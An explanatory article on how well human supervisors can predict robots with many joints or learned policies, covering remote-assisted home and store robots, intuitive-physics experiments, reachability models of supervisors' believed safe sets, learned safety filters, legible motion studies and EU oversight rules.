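# Whether a human supervisor can accurately predict what a high-dimensional robot will do

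## What the supervisor has to predict, and what makes a robot high-dimensional

Under human supervision, a robot acts on its own while a person watches and can step in. Companies use this arrangement in shops and, more recently, in private homes, where a robot can manage alone most of the time but not always. The supervisor has to know what the robot will do next in time to intervene, and many training methods and legal rules assume that a person can. That assumption seems safest for simple, repetitive machines and much less certain for a robot with dozens of joints whose behaviour comes from a neural network.

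One example is Isaac 0, a laundry-folding robot for the home that Weave Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, was shipping to Bay Area customers by February 2026. It stands on a fixed base and sees through cameras on its head, according to the technology magazine New Atlas. *Weave's $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* (Jungco, 2026) reported that the robot folds common garments in 30 to 90 minutes and that remote specialists correct its mistakes in real time when it gets stuck. A typical correction takes five to ten seconds, according to Sacra, a firm that researches companies for investors.

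A specialist watching Isaac 0 lift a crumpled shirt may need to predict four things. The first is the robot's goal, such as whether it is about to fold the shirt or turn it right side out. The second is the path its arm will take. The third is danger, meaning whether the robot is close to harming itself, a person or an object, perhaps because somebody has reached across the table for a sock. The fourth is a failure that hurts nobody but spoils the task, such as tucking a sleeve under the wrong layer.

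Evidence that people predict one of these four things well is not evidence that they predict the others well. A robot can fail at every fold without endangering anyone. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that a robot with an obvious goal may still move toward it in unexpected ways, by replanning abruptly or jittering.

### Supervisors and operators

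A supervisor here is a person who watches a robot act on its own and who may intervene. An operator directly commands all or part of the robot's movement. The same person can switch between these roles within a minute. Weave's specialist, for example, supervises while the robot folds and becomes an operator for the few seconds a correction takes.

The distinction between operating a robot and supervising one matters because news coverage of home robots often confuses the two. The best-known example is NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* describes how owners schedule sessions in which a 1X employee controls the robot from the company's California headquarters for anything beyond its basic tasks. The Czech outlet SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* adds that in an early press trial a person in a virtual-reality headset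 steered every movement. That person is an operator, who has little need to guess what the robot will do. When NEO works by itself and only the owner is there to watch it, the owner has to predict its behaviour. According to SMARTmania, rings of light at the robot's ears change colour while an employee is connected. The lights are useful because control of the same body can switch between a human and a neural network, and an onlooker who mistakes one for the other will expect the wrong behaviour.

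In a third, larger deployment, robots from the Tokyo company Telexistence restock shelves in Japanese convenience stores while staff in Manila monitor them around the clock. Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines* puts the number of stores at more than 300. Outsource Accelerator, relaying the same reporting by the magazine *Rest of World*, says that each worker manages up to 50 robots and that the robots falter about 4% of the time, when a person takes over with a headset and joysticks.

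Engineers call this division of labour supervisory control. In the standard definition, which Thomas Sheridan of MIT gave in 1992, people program a computer from time to time and keep receiving information from it, while the computer runs the moment-to-moment loop of sensing and acting. The robot may work alone while the person checks on it and intervenes, or it may carry out an instruction, report back and wait. Because the robot makes the fast corrections itself, a delay on the line from Manila to Tokyo slows the supervisor down without making the robot unstable. The scheme also lets designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human. The supervisor therefore has to predict the robot most accurately in the cases the designers could not solve, where its behaviour is least regular.

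### What goes into a prediction

Some terms from mechanics make the task more exact. A degree of freedom is one independent way in which a robot can move, usually one joint. The positions of all the joints at one moment make up the configuration. The state is whatever one needs in order to predict the motion, usually the configuration together with the velocities. Pagliarani and colleagues write the motion of a robot in two lines, here slightly simplified:

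M(q)q̈ + h(q, q̇) = B(q)u + τ

u = π(q, q̇, z)

Here q is the configuration, q̇ the velocities and q̈ the accelerations. M(q) is the robot's inertia, which varies with posture, so an outstretched arm is harder to swing than a folded one. The term h combines gravity, damping, elasticity and similar forces, B(q) turns the commands u into forces at the joints, and τ is the force from contact with people or things. The upper line is the dynamics, the rule by which the state changes under commands and outside forces. The lower line is the policy π, the rule that selects the robot's action. Its inputs are the state and z, which stands for everything else that affects the choice, such as the task, the surroundings and what the cameras pick up.

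Anyone who knew the current state, the dynamics, the policy and the future values of z and τ could compute the motion step by step. Supervisors instead rely on a mental model, an internal account of how the robot works that they use to predict what it will do. *Using Models of Cognition in HRI Evaluation and Design* (Goodrich, 2004; HRI is human-robot interaction) defines a mental model as a triple (S, A, C). S is the perceived state of the environment, A is a set of actions, and C is the set of consequences of taking an action in a given state, ranked by preference and with some sense of how often each occurs.

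Goodrich had in mind people who command robots, so the actions in A are the person's own. A supervisor has only a few actions (let the robot run, stop it, or take over), and the result of each depends on what the robot would otherwise have done. The triple therefore needs an extra step for a supervisor, who has to guess the robot's policy as well as the physics. A supervisor can get one right and the other wrong, for example by knowing exactly how an arm swings but having no idea why it has started to swing now.

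Research on situation awareness, a concept from aviation, describes the same work in terms of the person's attention. The most widely used psychological model, by Mica Endsley, has three levels. At the first, perception, the supervisor sees that the robot has gripped a sleeve. At the second, comprehension, the supervisor understands that it is the wrong sleeve for the current fold. At the third, projection, the supervisor predicts that the next pull will undo the fold. Projection depends on the other two levels and on a mental model good enough to predict what happens next. Automation tends to weaken all of this because it turns people into monitors, and people monitor badly over long, uneventful periods.

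Critics have long complained that the concept of situation awareness can be circular. An investigator infers from a bad response that the person had lost situation awareness, then uses that loss to explain the bad response. One way to avoid this is to ask people what will happen next and score their answers.

### Three senses of "high-dimensional"

A dimension is one independent quantity in a description, and people who call a robot high-dimensional may be describing different things.

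"High-dimensional" may refer to how many numbers it takes to describe the state of the robot's body. A simulated car driving at constant speed on flat ground needs three, two for position and one for heading. A robot arm with 7 joints needs 14, a position and a velocity for each joint, and a robot with 24 degrees of freedom needs 48. Humanoids need far more. *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post that relays the manufacturer's data, lists 7 degrees of freedom for each of NEO's arms, 6 for each leg, 3 for the neck, 2 for the spine and 22 for each hand. That makes 75, including 44 in the hands. The state then has 150 numbers, or 162 with the body's position and orientation in the room and how fast both are changing.

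"High-dimensional" may describe the team. Fifty ordinary arms with 14 state variables each have a joint state of 700 variables. A team strains the supervisor's attention, which is a different kind of difficulty from the one a humanoid poses. The supervisor in Manila can usually ignore 49 robots while looking at one, whereas nobody can ignore a humanoid's legs while judging where its hand will end up. In Goodrich's account of memory, a person can keep a few mental models active at once but can use only one at a time to select a response.

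Or they may mean the policy's input. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, and a policy that works from camera images can in principle respond to any of them. Isaac 0 is an example. Sacra reports that it runs a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into robot movements. In the equations above, this kind of dimension enters through z. A supervisor cannot see it by looking at the robot, yet a crease in a shirt or a change in the light may alter what the robot does next.

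These senses of "high-dimensional" are independent. The three-variable car has high-dimensional input when a network steers it by camera, while a 75-joint humanoid that replays one recorded dance is easy to predict for anyone who has seen the dance. An experiment with a simple body and a camera-driven policy may therefore provide a lot of evidence about learned policies but very little about joints. Much published work on human prediction uses simulated cars or grid worlds (small boards on which a simulated agent moves square by square), and results from these settings do not carry over to a humanoid merely because both are called complex.

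### What "accurate" can mean

For safety purposes, a supervisor's prediction is accurate if it is correct in situations the supervisor has not seen before. A supervisor who can recall what the robot did with the last twenty towels may have learned a rule or only memorised those episodes. Testing them on a new garment, or a familiar one in an odd heap, helps show which. How well supervisors feel they understand the robot can differ from how accurately they predict it. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend measuring the two separately, using questionnaires on perceived predictability and surprise as well as behavioural measures such as how accurately people anticipate the robot and how often they intervene.

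A supervisor can have a high share of correct predictions without being useful. If the 4% from the convenience stores is taken as a share of attempts, a supervisor who always predicts that the robot will manage is right 96% of the time but never catches a case where it needs help. It matters more how many of those cases the supervisor catches, how early, and with how many false positives, meaning interventions when the robot would have coped alone. Predictions also have to be specific enough to act on. "Its elbow will pass over the edge of the table in two seconds" helps someone whose arm is in the way, while "it will fold the shirt" does not.

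Companies do publish intervention counts, but these cannot substitute for any of this. In a statement on the website of Physical Intelligence, a developer of robot policies that it works with, Weave lists fewer interventions by its remote specialists as one of the improvements from newer models. That is a fair measure of the robot's progress, but it cannot show whether the specialists predicted the failures or only noticed a bad fold after the robot had made it.

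### Where practice takes the mental model for granted

For training robots from human corrections, Pagliarani and colleagues propose estimating which motions people expect by fitting a statistical model to demonstrations, then multiplying each motion's probability by the probability that a person watching would let it proceed. Motions that nobody interrupts therefore gain weight. This is a reasonable measure of what people will tolerate, and the proposal treats it as a proxy that researchers should check against people's measured anticipation. But the record is the same whether a supervisor didn't intervene because they missed a danger or because they correctly judged that there was none. Any method that takes a lack of intervention to mean a motion is safe will therefore misclassify motions whose danger the supervisor missed.

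Another is that robots are updated while in service. Jungco reports that Isaac 0 improves through weekly updates. Each update may change the policy, but a specialist's mental model was formed on earlier versions. The robot may get better on average but temporarily become harder to predict for the people who know it best.

The assumption also appears in law. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that several countries, including Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa, already require some human involvement in AI-driven decisions. The European Union's AI Act is more specific. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. They must deliver each system so that overseers can, "as appropriate and proportionate",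 "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor it, including for "unexpected performance". Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the system, interpret its output correctly, override it, and halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

The article doesn't use the word "predict", but nobody can notice unexpected performance without an expectation, so the duty to monitor requires a roughly correct mental model. The provider has a duty to enable understanding, but the article contains no test of whether a given overseer has achieved it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* treats the standard for "effective" oversight as an open problem. Whoever presses the stop button also has to judge whether stopping is safe at that moment. A folding robot on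 a fixed base can freeze where it is, but a humanoid in mid-step may fall over if its motors stop.

Article 14 will mostly not apply directly to robots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI" that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also moved machinery into the group of products to which only a few of the Act's provisions apply, not including Article 14. Instead, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements, including human oversight, and apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). EUROGIP,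 a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, thinks the change reorganises duties rather than removing them, but cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

Some robot behaviour may fall outside the requirements even then. An AI system in a machine counts as high-risk if it is a safety component or is itself the regulated product, and the Omnibus's recitals say that functions serving only user assistance, efficiency, automation or convenience are not safety functions. Software that detects a person in the robot's way would plausibly qualify as a safety component, but a policy that only folds shirts might not, even though it controls how the arms move.

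## How a supervisor judges that a robot is in danger

A supervisor has to judge danger before anything has gone wrong. The specialist watching Isaac 0 must decide, while its arm is some distance from somebody's hand, whether the arm will hit the hand and whether the robot can still avoid it. Psychologists have measured how well people make similar predictions about falling blocks and bouncing balls. In 2018, engineers at the University of California, Berkeley, used one theory from that research to build a mathematical model that predicts when a robot's supervisor will step in and when they will do so too early.

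### Mental simulation of physics

The theory is that people predict physical events by roughly simulating them in their heads. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, called the mechanism an "intuitive physics engine", after the software that moves objects in video games. The mental engine starts with an uncertain estimate of where things are and applies approximate physical rules over many short time steps. It repeats this a few times from slightly different starting positions, and the person's judgement reflects the average outcome.

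In the basic experiment, 13 people looked at 60 towers of ten blocks, six times each, and rated from 1 to 7 whether each tower would fall. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the predictions of a simulation that included a little noise in the block positions and an outside force about as strong as a light tap. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.64 with what the towers really did. Converted to a yes or no, they were right 66% of the time, and seeing the correct outcome after every trial did not improve people's answers.

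A supervisor's usefulness depends on how well people predict towers (the 66%), not on how well the theory predicts people (the 0.92). Some of people's errors were systematic. One tower was so finely balanced that it stood, yet people rated it among the most unstable. The noisy simulation gave the same wrong answer, because almost any slightly different tower would have collapsed. The scatter in people's answers suggested that each judgement rested on only about three to seven simulation runs.

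*Sources of uncertainty in intuitive physics* (Smith and Vul, 2013) examined where errors arise when people predict an object's motion. Its 52 participants moved a paddle to catch a ball that disappeared behind a screen partway along its path. They caught it 43.8% of the time, against 11% by chance. The rate was 69% with the shortest hidden path and no bounces, and 32% with the longest path and two bounces. Misjudging the ball's starting position explained little of the error. Most of it built up during the imagined motion and at the bounces, and as people became less certain they shifted their guesses toward the middle of the screen. The experiment did not involve a robot, but a supervisor should expect to do worse for the same reason when predicting further ahead, or past the moment when a gripper touches something.

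### Criticism of the simulation theory

*The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (Davis and Marcus, 2015) accepts that people sometimes simulate but argues that simulation makes up at most a small part of physical reasoning. A ten-block tower has 60 degrees of freedom, since each block can shift in three directions and turn about three axes. A push at one end changes the forces at the other, so a physics engine has to compute all the blocks together. An earlier study of pulleys by the psychologist Mary Hegarty suggested that people instead trace the chain of causes from one part to the next.

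Davis and Marcus also object that accuracy varies widely between tasks that share the same physics. When people draw the path of a pendulum bob after someone cuts the string, many drawings are not even roughly right, but the same people do much better when placing a bucket to catch the bob. *Different physical intuitions exist between tasks, not domains* reports a similar contrast and concludes that how good people's physical knowledge looks depends on how researchers measure it. A supervisor who cannot describe where a robot's elbow will go may still press the stop button at the right moment, so a test that relies on descriptions could underrate them.

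*Broken Physics* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2020) challenges the simulation account more directly. It found a conjunction fallacy in physical reasoning, in which people rate two events together as more probable than one of the two alone. Someone who simply counted the outcomes of simulated runs could not make this error, because every run that contains both events also contains each one. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* later found the fallacy in some new set-ups but not in others. *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning* defends the simulation account by proposing that people simulate only the parts of a scene they consider relevant, and reports that a model built this way fits the fallacy closely.

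*The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman, 2025) concludes that people can imagine only one object moving at a time. People could say when a single ball would land after it vanished from the screen, but they did badly with two. A cash reward did not help, according to Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025). People did slightly better when the two balls had moved in tandem, and much better when both stayed visible.

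A robot's links stay visible and pull on one another, so the limit may not apply to them directly. But the supervisor still has to imagine what they will do in the next two seconds. The towers suggest that a person can give a fairly good answer about a system with 60 degrees of freedom if the question is coarse, such as whether it will fall. Most people can't answer exact questions about when and where, even with two balls. People can also reason without simulating. Smith, Dechter and colleagues (2013) found that they use qualitative reasoning when it is more informative, for instance when walls leave a ball only one place to go. Similarly, a supervisor who knows that a robot is bolted to the floor can rule out a collision across the room without simulating its motion.

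### True and believed safe sets

Engineers have their own way of deciding whether a robot is in danger, called reachability analysis. It begins with the robot's dynamics, which McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, write as

ẋ = f(x, u, d)

where x is the state, u the robot's command and d a disturbance such as a gust of wind. The engineer marks out a keep-out set K of states that count as failures, such as overlapping an obstacle, and chooses a function l(x) that is negative inside K and positive outside. The distance to the obstacle's edge will do, with a minus sign for points inside it.

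The value V(x) is the lowest l that the robot will reach from state x under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance. If V(x) is negative, no control can guarantee that the robot will avoid failure, even if it hasn't touched anything yet. For example, a car speeding towards a wall one metre away has a positive l but a negative V. The safe set is every state where V(x) is zero or more. A "minimally invasive" safety controller leaves the robot alone inside this set and takes over at its boundary with the best evasive action.

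McPherson and colleagues model the supervisor as a controller of this type who has the physics wrong. The supervisor believes in dynamics f_S, which may differ from f, and these produce a believed value V_S and a believed safe set. The supervisor intervenes when

V_S(x) ≤ μ

where μ is a margin for comfort. Because people are inconsistent, a noisier version of the model adds a random amount to μ each time the supervisor makes a judgement. In these terms, a false positive occurs when V_S(x) has fallen to the margin but V(x) is still positive and the robot has noticed the obstacle.

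Nobody can observe f_S directly, so an engineer infers it from the states x₁ to x_p in which a person intervened. The engineer first computes a value function for each of several candidate beliefs about the robot. For a given candidate, the best estimate of μ is the average of its values at the intervention points, and the best estimate of the noise is their variance σ². With these estimates, the likelihood of the data is (2πeσ²)^(−p/2), which is largest for the candidate with the smallest variance. Intuitively, a person who reasons with a certain picture of the car will intervene at the same believed level of danger whether the car approaches head-on or at an angle, and only the right candidate gives those different positions similar values.

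The rule is weak because it measures spread in values rather than positions. A candidate whose value function is flat where the person intervened will have a small variance even if it doesn't resemble what the person believes.

Once the engineer has an estimate of the supervisor's safe set, the robots use it in place of their own and begin to avoid an obstacle at the point where the supervisor would start to worry. If a robot goes past that point anyway, an ideal supervisor can conclude that it has not seen the obstacle. The supervisor's prediction becomes correct because the robot's behaviour has changed to match it, without the supervisor learning anything about the robot's dynamics.

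### A worked example

The robot in the study is a simulated car that moves at a constant speed of 3 and can only steer, with a maximum turn rate of 1. Its tightest turn therefore has a radius R of 3/1 = 3. A supervisor who believes the maximum turn rate is 0.75 expects a radius of 3/0.75 = 4.

Suppose the car is heading straight for the centre of a round obstacle of radius r, at a distance D from that centre. If it turns as hard as it can, it follows a circle whose own centre lies R to one side. The car just misses when the distance between the two centres equals R + r, so

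D² + R² = (R + r)², which gives D = √(2Rr + r²)

For an obstacle of radius 1, the car can safely wait to turn until D = √7, or about 2.65, but the supervisor thinks it must turn by D = √9 = 3. With a margin of zero, any intervention between D = 3 and D = 2.65 is a false positive if the car has seen the obstacle.

The car crosses that band in only about 0.12 units of time. But a minimally invasive controller takes it through the band on every head-on approach, because the controller waits until the last safe moment to act.

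### The 2018 experiment

McPherson and colleagues recruited 12 people aged 18 to 29. Each drove the simulated car by keyboard for a minute to get a feel for it. They then watched scenes of a car approaching an obstacle and chose when to intervene. The researchers fitted a safe set to each person's choices, using candidate turn rates between 0 and 3.

In the last phase, the participants supervised teams of cars that crossed a screen with ten obstacles. A car had an 80% chance of detecting an obstacle, and the supervisor had to remove any that a car had missed. Removing an obstacle lost the supervisor half as many points as a crash, and a new obstacle appeared elsewhere, so trying to clear the screen didn't help. Everyone supervised three kinds of team, in pairs and in a balanced order. The standard team used the true safe set, and the learned team used the set fitted to that participant. The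 conservative team used the true dynamics but treated each obstacle as twice its real size.

| Team | Earlier interventions inside its safe set | Predicted false positives relative to standard | False positives per trial | Observed relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 397 of 440 | 100% | 12.54 | 100% |
| Learned | 220 of 440 | 55.4% | 7.31 | 58.3% |
| Conservative | 115 of 440 | 29% | 4.68 | 37.3% |

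The predictions use the interventions from the earlier phase. If a person intervened at a state that a team treats as safe, the model predicts a false positive when that team's cars pass through similar states. The match for the learned team is less impressive than it looks, because its cars turn at the person's average intervention level, which by design puts about half of the interventions at states the team treats as safe. Still, the choices people made while watching one car predicted fairly well how they would treat a team.

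The learned and conservative teams both produced significantly fewer false positives than the standard team (p = 0.0328 for the learned team) and did not differ significantly from each other. Participants did not significantly prefer the learned team to the conservative one (p = 0.8), although the learned team took shorter detours for 9 of the 11 people in the results. They also did not trust the learned team significantly more than the standard team (p = 0.21). The study was too small to show that the learned and conservative teams are equally good, but it gives no reason to fit a model to each supervisor when keeping robots well clear of obstacles works at least as well on false positives. Shorter detours might justify the effort in a crowded warehouse.

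McPherson and colleagues excluded people whose learned sets did not fit the model's assumption that supervisors are cautious. (They describe the rule as requiring "supersets" of the standard safe set, but their own definitions call for subsets, so they probably meant the unsafe sets.) They do not state how many people this removed, but the results cover 11 of the 12 recruits. They list collisions among their measures but report no figures for them, so the experiment shows how often supervisors stepped in needlessly but not how often they failed to step in when a car needed help.

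### The error the model rules out

That exclusion rests on the assumption that a supervisor never lets a robot leave the true safe set. In the estimation, this means assuming that people do not overrate the robot's agility, but overrating it is the dangerous mistake. A supervisor who believes that the car's maximum turn rate is 1.5 expects a turning radius of 2 and a last safe distance of √5, or about 2.24. If this supervisor uses a margin of zero, then between 2.65 and 2.24 they believe the car can still escape when a collision is already unavoidable.

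Some of the study's interventions appear to have come late. Of the 440 in the earlier phase, 43, or about one in ten, fell outside the standard safe set, when the car was no longer guaranteed to be able to avoid a collision. The model can account for these as noise around a cautious boundary, and some may be slow key presses, but the danger to someone in front of the robot is much the same whatever the cause.

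People may also be more prone to this error with real machines than with a dot on a screen. Tian and Tomizuka (2023) remark in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* that it is easy to underestimate a robot's inertia. Someone who does so will expect a heavy arm to stop or turn sooner than it can.

Adapting the robot to such a supervisor would put it in more danger, because it would copy a boundary that lies too close to the obstacle. An engineer could prevent this by making the robot obey whichever boundary is stricter, its own or the supervisor's. But this helps only when the robot has detected the obstacle. The supervisor is there to catch the obstacles the robot misses, and in those cases nothing corrects the supervisor's overly optimistic judgment.

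Two other assumptions are doubtful. In the model, the supervisor has something like the solution to an optimal control problem, in which the robot always makes the best possible escape. The experiments on mental simulation used blocks and balls, which do not steer, and suggested that people run only a few simulations at a time. McPherson and colleagues say that they did not set out to verify how people think. A supervisor who stepped in whenever a car came within a certain distance might have produced much of the same data. The success of the conservative team, whose only change was a larger buffer, also fits that explanation.

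The model also leaves out most of the robot's policy. A supervisor needs to know whether the robot will escape, and V(x) describes only whether it can. In the experiment, the only uncertainty was whether a car had detected the obstacle. With a learned policy, much more is uncertain, including the robot's goal.

Finally, the car had three state variables, and people's beliefs about it could vary in only one number, the turn rate. *Rolling Motion Along an Incline* cites early findings that people have trouble judging mechanical systems when more than one parameter affects the motion. A robot arm has several such parameters at every joint. The paper adds that the difficulty depends on context and that people can do well when a rich scene gives them the right information.

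### Why the calculation does not scale

McPherson and colleagues say that their approach applies wherever reachability analysis is tractable. The traditional way to compute V is to calculate its value at every point on a grid of possible states, repeating until the values stop changing. With 100 points for each variable, the car's grid has 100³, or 10⁶, points. An arm with 7 joints has 14 state variables, so its grid has 100¹⁴, or 10²⁸, points. A computer that updates a billion points a second would finish one pass over the car's grid in a thousandth of a second and one pass over the arm's in about 300 billion years. A humanoid such as NEO has at least 150 state variables, so its grid would have at least 10³⁰⁰ points.

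A coarser grid does not make the method practical, because it is too crude to distinguish a near miss from a collision. Ten points per variable would reduce the arm's grid to 10¹⁴ points, and each pass would take about 28 hours. But if a shoulder joint turns through 180 degrees, neighbouring points are 20 degrees apart, which moves the hand of a metre-long arm by about 35 centimetres.

Modelling the supervisor multiplies the computation again, because estimating what the supervisor believes requires a separate value function for every candidate belief. A short list of candidates is enough if the only unknown is a turn rate. But if the supervisor may be wrong about ten quantities, such as the weight of each link and the strength of each motor, trying ten values of each gives ten billion combinations.

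### Learned approximations

Engineers now avoid the grid by training a neural network to estimate the value. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives the condition that the network has to approximate, here for a robot that acts in discrete steps and without disturbances:

V(s) = min{ h(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

Here s is the state, a is the action, and h has the same role as l. A state is only as safe as the worse of the robot's current situation and the best situation it can secure with its next action. Reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error, adjusts the estimates until the two sides of the equation roughly agree on the states the robot visits. It doesn't have to list every state, so a large number of variables no longer makes the calculation impossible. However, the resulting estimate lacks the guarantee that made reachability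 attractive.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) extended the method from joint positions to camera images. It notes that reachability had in practice been limited to low-dimensional states and hand-written rules for avoiding collisions. Its "latent safety filters" use a world model, a neural network that summarises each image as a shorter list of numbers, the latent state, and learns to predict how the scene will change when the robot acts. A classifier marks which latent states count as failures, and the value calculation is done on the latent states. This lets the filter guard against failures that are hard to write as an equation, such as spilling the contents of a bag. A sleeve tucked under the wrong layer might be another, so the same mathematics can cover spoiled tasks as well as dangerous ones.

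Later work addresses weaknesses in these filters. A world model is least reliable in situations unlike its training data, and *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) aims to keep the robot from failing there. Existing filters also switch abruptly from the policy that does the task to the policy that keeps the robot safe, which to someone watching would look as if the robot had suddenly dropped what it was doing. Nakamura, Bishop and Man (2025) address this problem in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*. They found that a smoother filter needs accurate values for the task policy's actions, and that networks trained only on data from the safety policy estimate those values badly.

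All of these filters estimate the robot's own safe set. Even *Safety with Agency*, a 2025 paper on AI-assisted motorsport with "human-centered" in its subtitle, defines its filter's target as the car's maximal safe set. The driver is an operator in the sense used here, but the computed boundary depends on what the car can do, not on what the driver believes it can do.

*Integrating Perceptions* (2025) comes closer to the supervisor's perspective by adding a personal parameter to a measure of physical safety, to account for how differently people perceive the same robot. It tests this measure in a simulated rescue. People felt safer when the robot behaved predictably and consistently, and their responses fell into a small number of types. Participants who played the casualty felt less safe after repeated exposure to the robot. These results describe how safe people felt, which is different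 from how well they could predict what the robot would do. No widely known study has since estimated the set of states a supervisor believes are safe for a robot arm or a humanoid.

One obstacle is that the 2018 method requires a set of candidate beliefs. For the car, each candidate was a turn rate, which a person could plausibly have an opinion about. A world model has a very large number of internal weights, none of which corresponds to anything a supervisor believes about the robot.

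A simpler option is to assume that the supervisor ranks states by danger just as the robot's value network does, and to estimate only the margin μ. McPherson and colleagues describe this as the special case in which the supervisor's model is perfect. Estimating the margin would show whether one specialist steps in earlier than another, but not whether a specialist fears the wrong things. It would also depend on values recorded while the robot followed its ordinary task policy, and Nakamura and colleagues found the learned estimates inaccurate under that policy.

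## How observers expect a robot to move and infer its goal

A supervisor can often predict what a robot will do without knowing its dynamics. Someone who sees an arm set off towards a mug can guess that it will pick the mug up, and roughly which way the hand will travel. The observer assumes that the robot has a goal and moves efficiently towards it, which psychologists call the principle of rational action. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) reports that people apply this principle to machines as well as to each other, and cites an experiment in which infants of six and a half months attributed goals to a humanoid robot.

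### From goal to motion, and from motion to goal

Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa expressed the principle mathematically for robots in 2013. They defined a motion as predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and as legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it early and confidently.

Both calculations use a cost C, which measures how inefficient the observer would consider a trajectory. The simplest choice is its length. The predictability score of a whole trajectory ξ is

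predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

so the observer expects the cheapest trajectory most, and each extra unit of cost cuts a trajectory's probability to about 37% of what it was.

For the inference from motion to goal, suppose the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q. The probability that it is heading for goal G is then proportional to

P(G) × exp(−C[S to Q] − W_G(Q)) / exp(−W_G(S))

P(G) is how likely the goal G seemed before the robot moved, and W_G(Q) is the minimum cost of reaching G from Q. The fraction compares the best path to G that begins with the motion seen so far to the best path to G the robot could have taken. A goal becomes less probable if the observed motion would be a detour on the way to it.

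For example, a robot's hand starts 5 units from each of two mugs, A and B, which are equally likely goals, and the cost of a path is its length. The hand moves 2 units, which leaves it 3 from A and 4 from B. The whole path to A would be 2 + 3 = 5 units, the minimum, so the fraction for A is 1. The whole path to B would be 2 + 4 = 6 units, one more than the minimum, so the fraction for B is e⁻¹, or 0.37. The probability of A is then 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.73. It would be 0.88 if the observer gave each unit of distance twice the weight.

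The mugs in this example are about 50 degrees apart as seen from the start. If they were only 10 degrees apart, the same straight reach would leave the hand 3 units from A and 3.05 from B, and the probability of A would be just 0.51. If the hand instead set off 40 degrees to the side of A away from B, after 2 units it would be 3.70 from A and 4.02 from B, which would raise the probability of A to 0.58. But the whole trip would then be at least 5.70 units long, and an observer who already knew the goal would consider it only half as probable as the straight reach. Predictability and legibility can therefore conflict when goals are close together, because the efficient path that observers expect reveals little about the goal, and a path that reveals more is less efficient.

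### Generating legible motion

To generate legible motion, Dragan and Srinivasa score a trajectory by the average probability that an observer would give to the true goal while watching it, with more weight on the early part. The algorithm starts from the most efficient trajectory and repeatedly adjusts it in small steps that raise the score. When two objects are on a table, the hand's path comes to bend away from the one it is not going to pick up. Animators have long used this kind of exaggeration to make a character's intention clear, and here it results from the optimization without being explicitly programmed.

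The algorithm can also bend the path too far. In the two-object case, every further bend raises the score, so there is no limit to how roundabout the path can become, and a person watching would eventually suspect that the robot was broken. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap the value of the cost function and call everything below the cap a "trust region", because they trust their model of the observer only there.

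Exaggerating the motion does not help when the goal lies between two other objects, because bending the path either way suggests the wrong one. The straight path is already the most legible there. The algorithm may also bring the hand closer to an obstacle than people expect, because this makes the goal clearer. A supervisor who judges danger mainly by distance might then intervene unnecessarily.

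### What the user studies found

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a moving dot, a human reaching, and HERB, a mobile robot with two arms. Some participants imagined how the character would reach a known object, then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched. Motion designed to be predictable scored 0.8 higher on average than motion designed to be legible. Other participants stopped the video once they thought they knew the goal. On a score that combined speed and correctness, legible motion averaged 6.75 and predictable motion 5.73, against 2.5 for random guessing. Both differences were statistically significant, but each explained only about 2% of the variation in people's responses.

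The study found the difference in predictability for the dot and the human but not for HERB, its one complex robot. It did find the difference in legibility for HERB, but this is weak evidence about the robot's many joints. To make the comparison fair, the researchers kept HERB's elbow and fingers the same in both videos and varied only the path of the hand.

A further study used only the dot and varied the cap on how much it could exaggerate its motion. Among 297 people, legibility improved as the cap rose to 40 and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the motion. Those who watched a dot with a cap of 320 were less confident than those who watched one with a cap of 40, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object.

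These studies used videos, but in her doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan also tested people working beside a robot. Legible motion led to better collaboration than predictable motion, and predictable motion led to better collaboration than motion that only reached the goal without a collision. The first difference was smaller than the second.

A recent experiment with operators found a much larger gain in accuracy. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), 20 people used a joystick to steer a dot towards one of two nearby targets, while a program guessed which target they wanted and helped them towards it. Halfway through, the screen paused and the participants said which target the program had inferred. They were right in 54% of trials when the program took the direct route, barely better than chance. Accuracy rose to 96% with moderately legible assistance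 and 99% with highly legible assistance, although some participants found the strongest setting too assertive.

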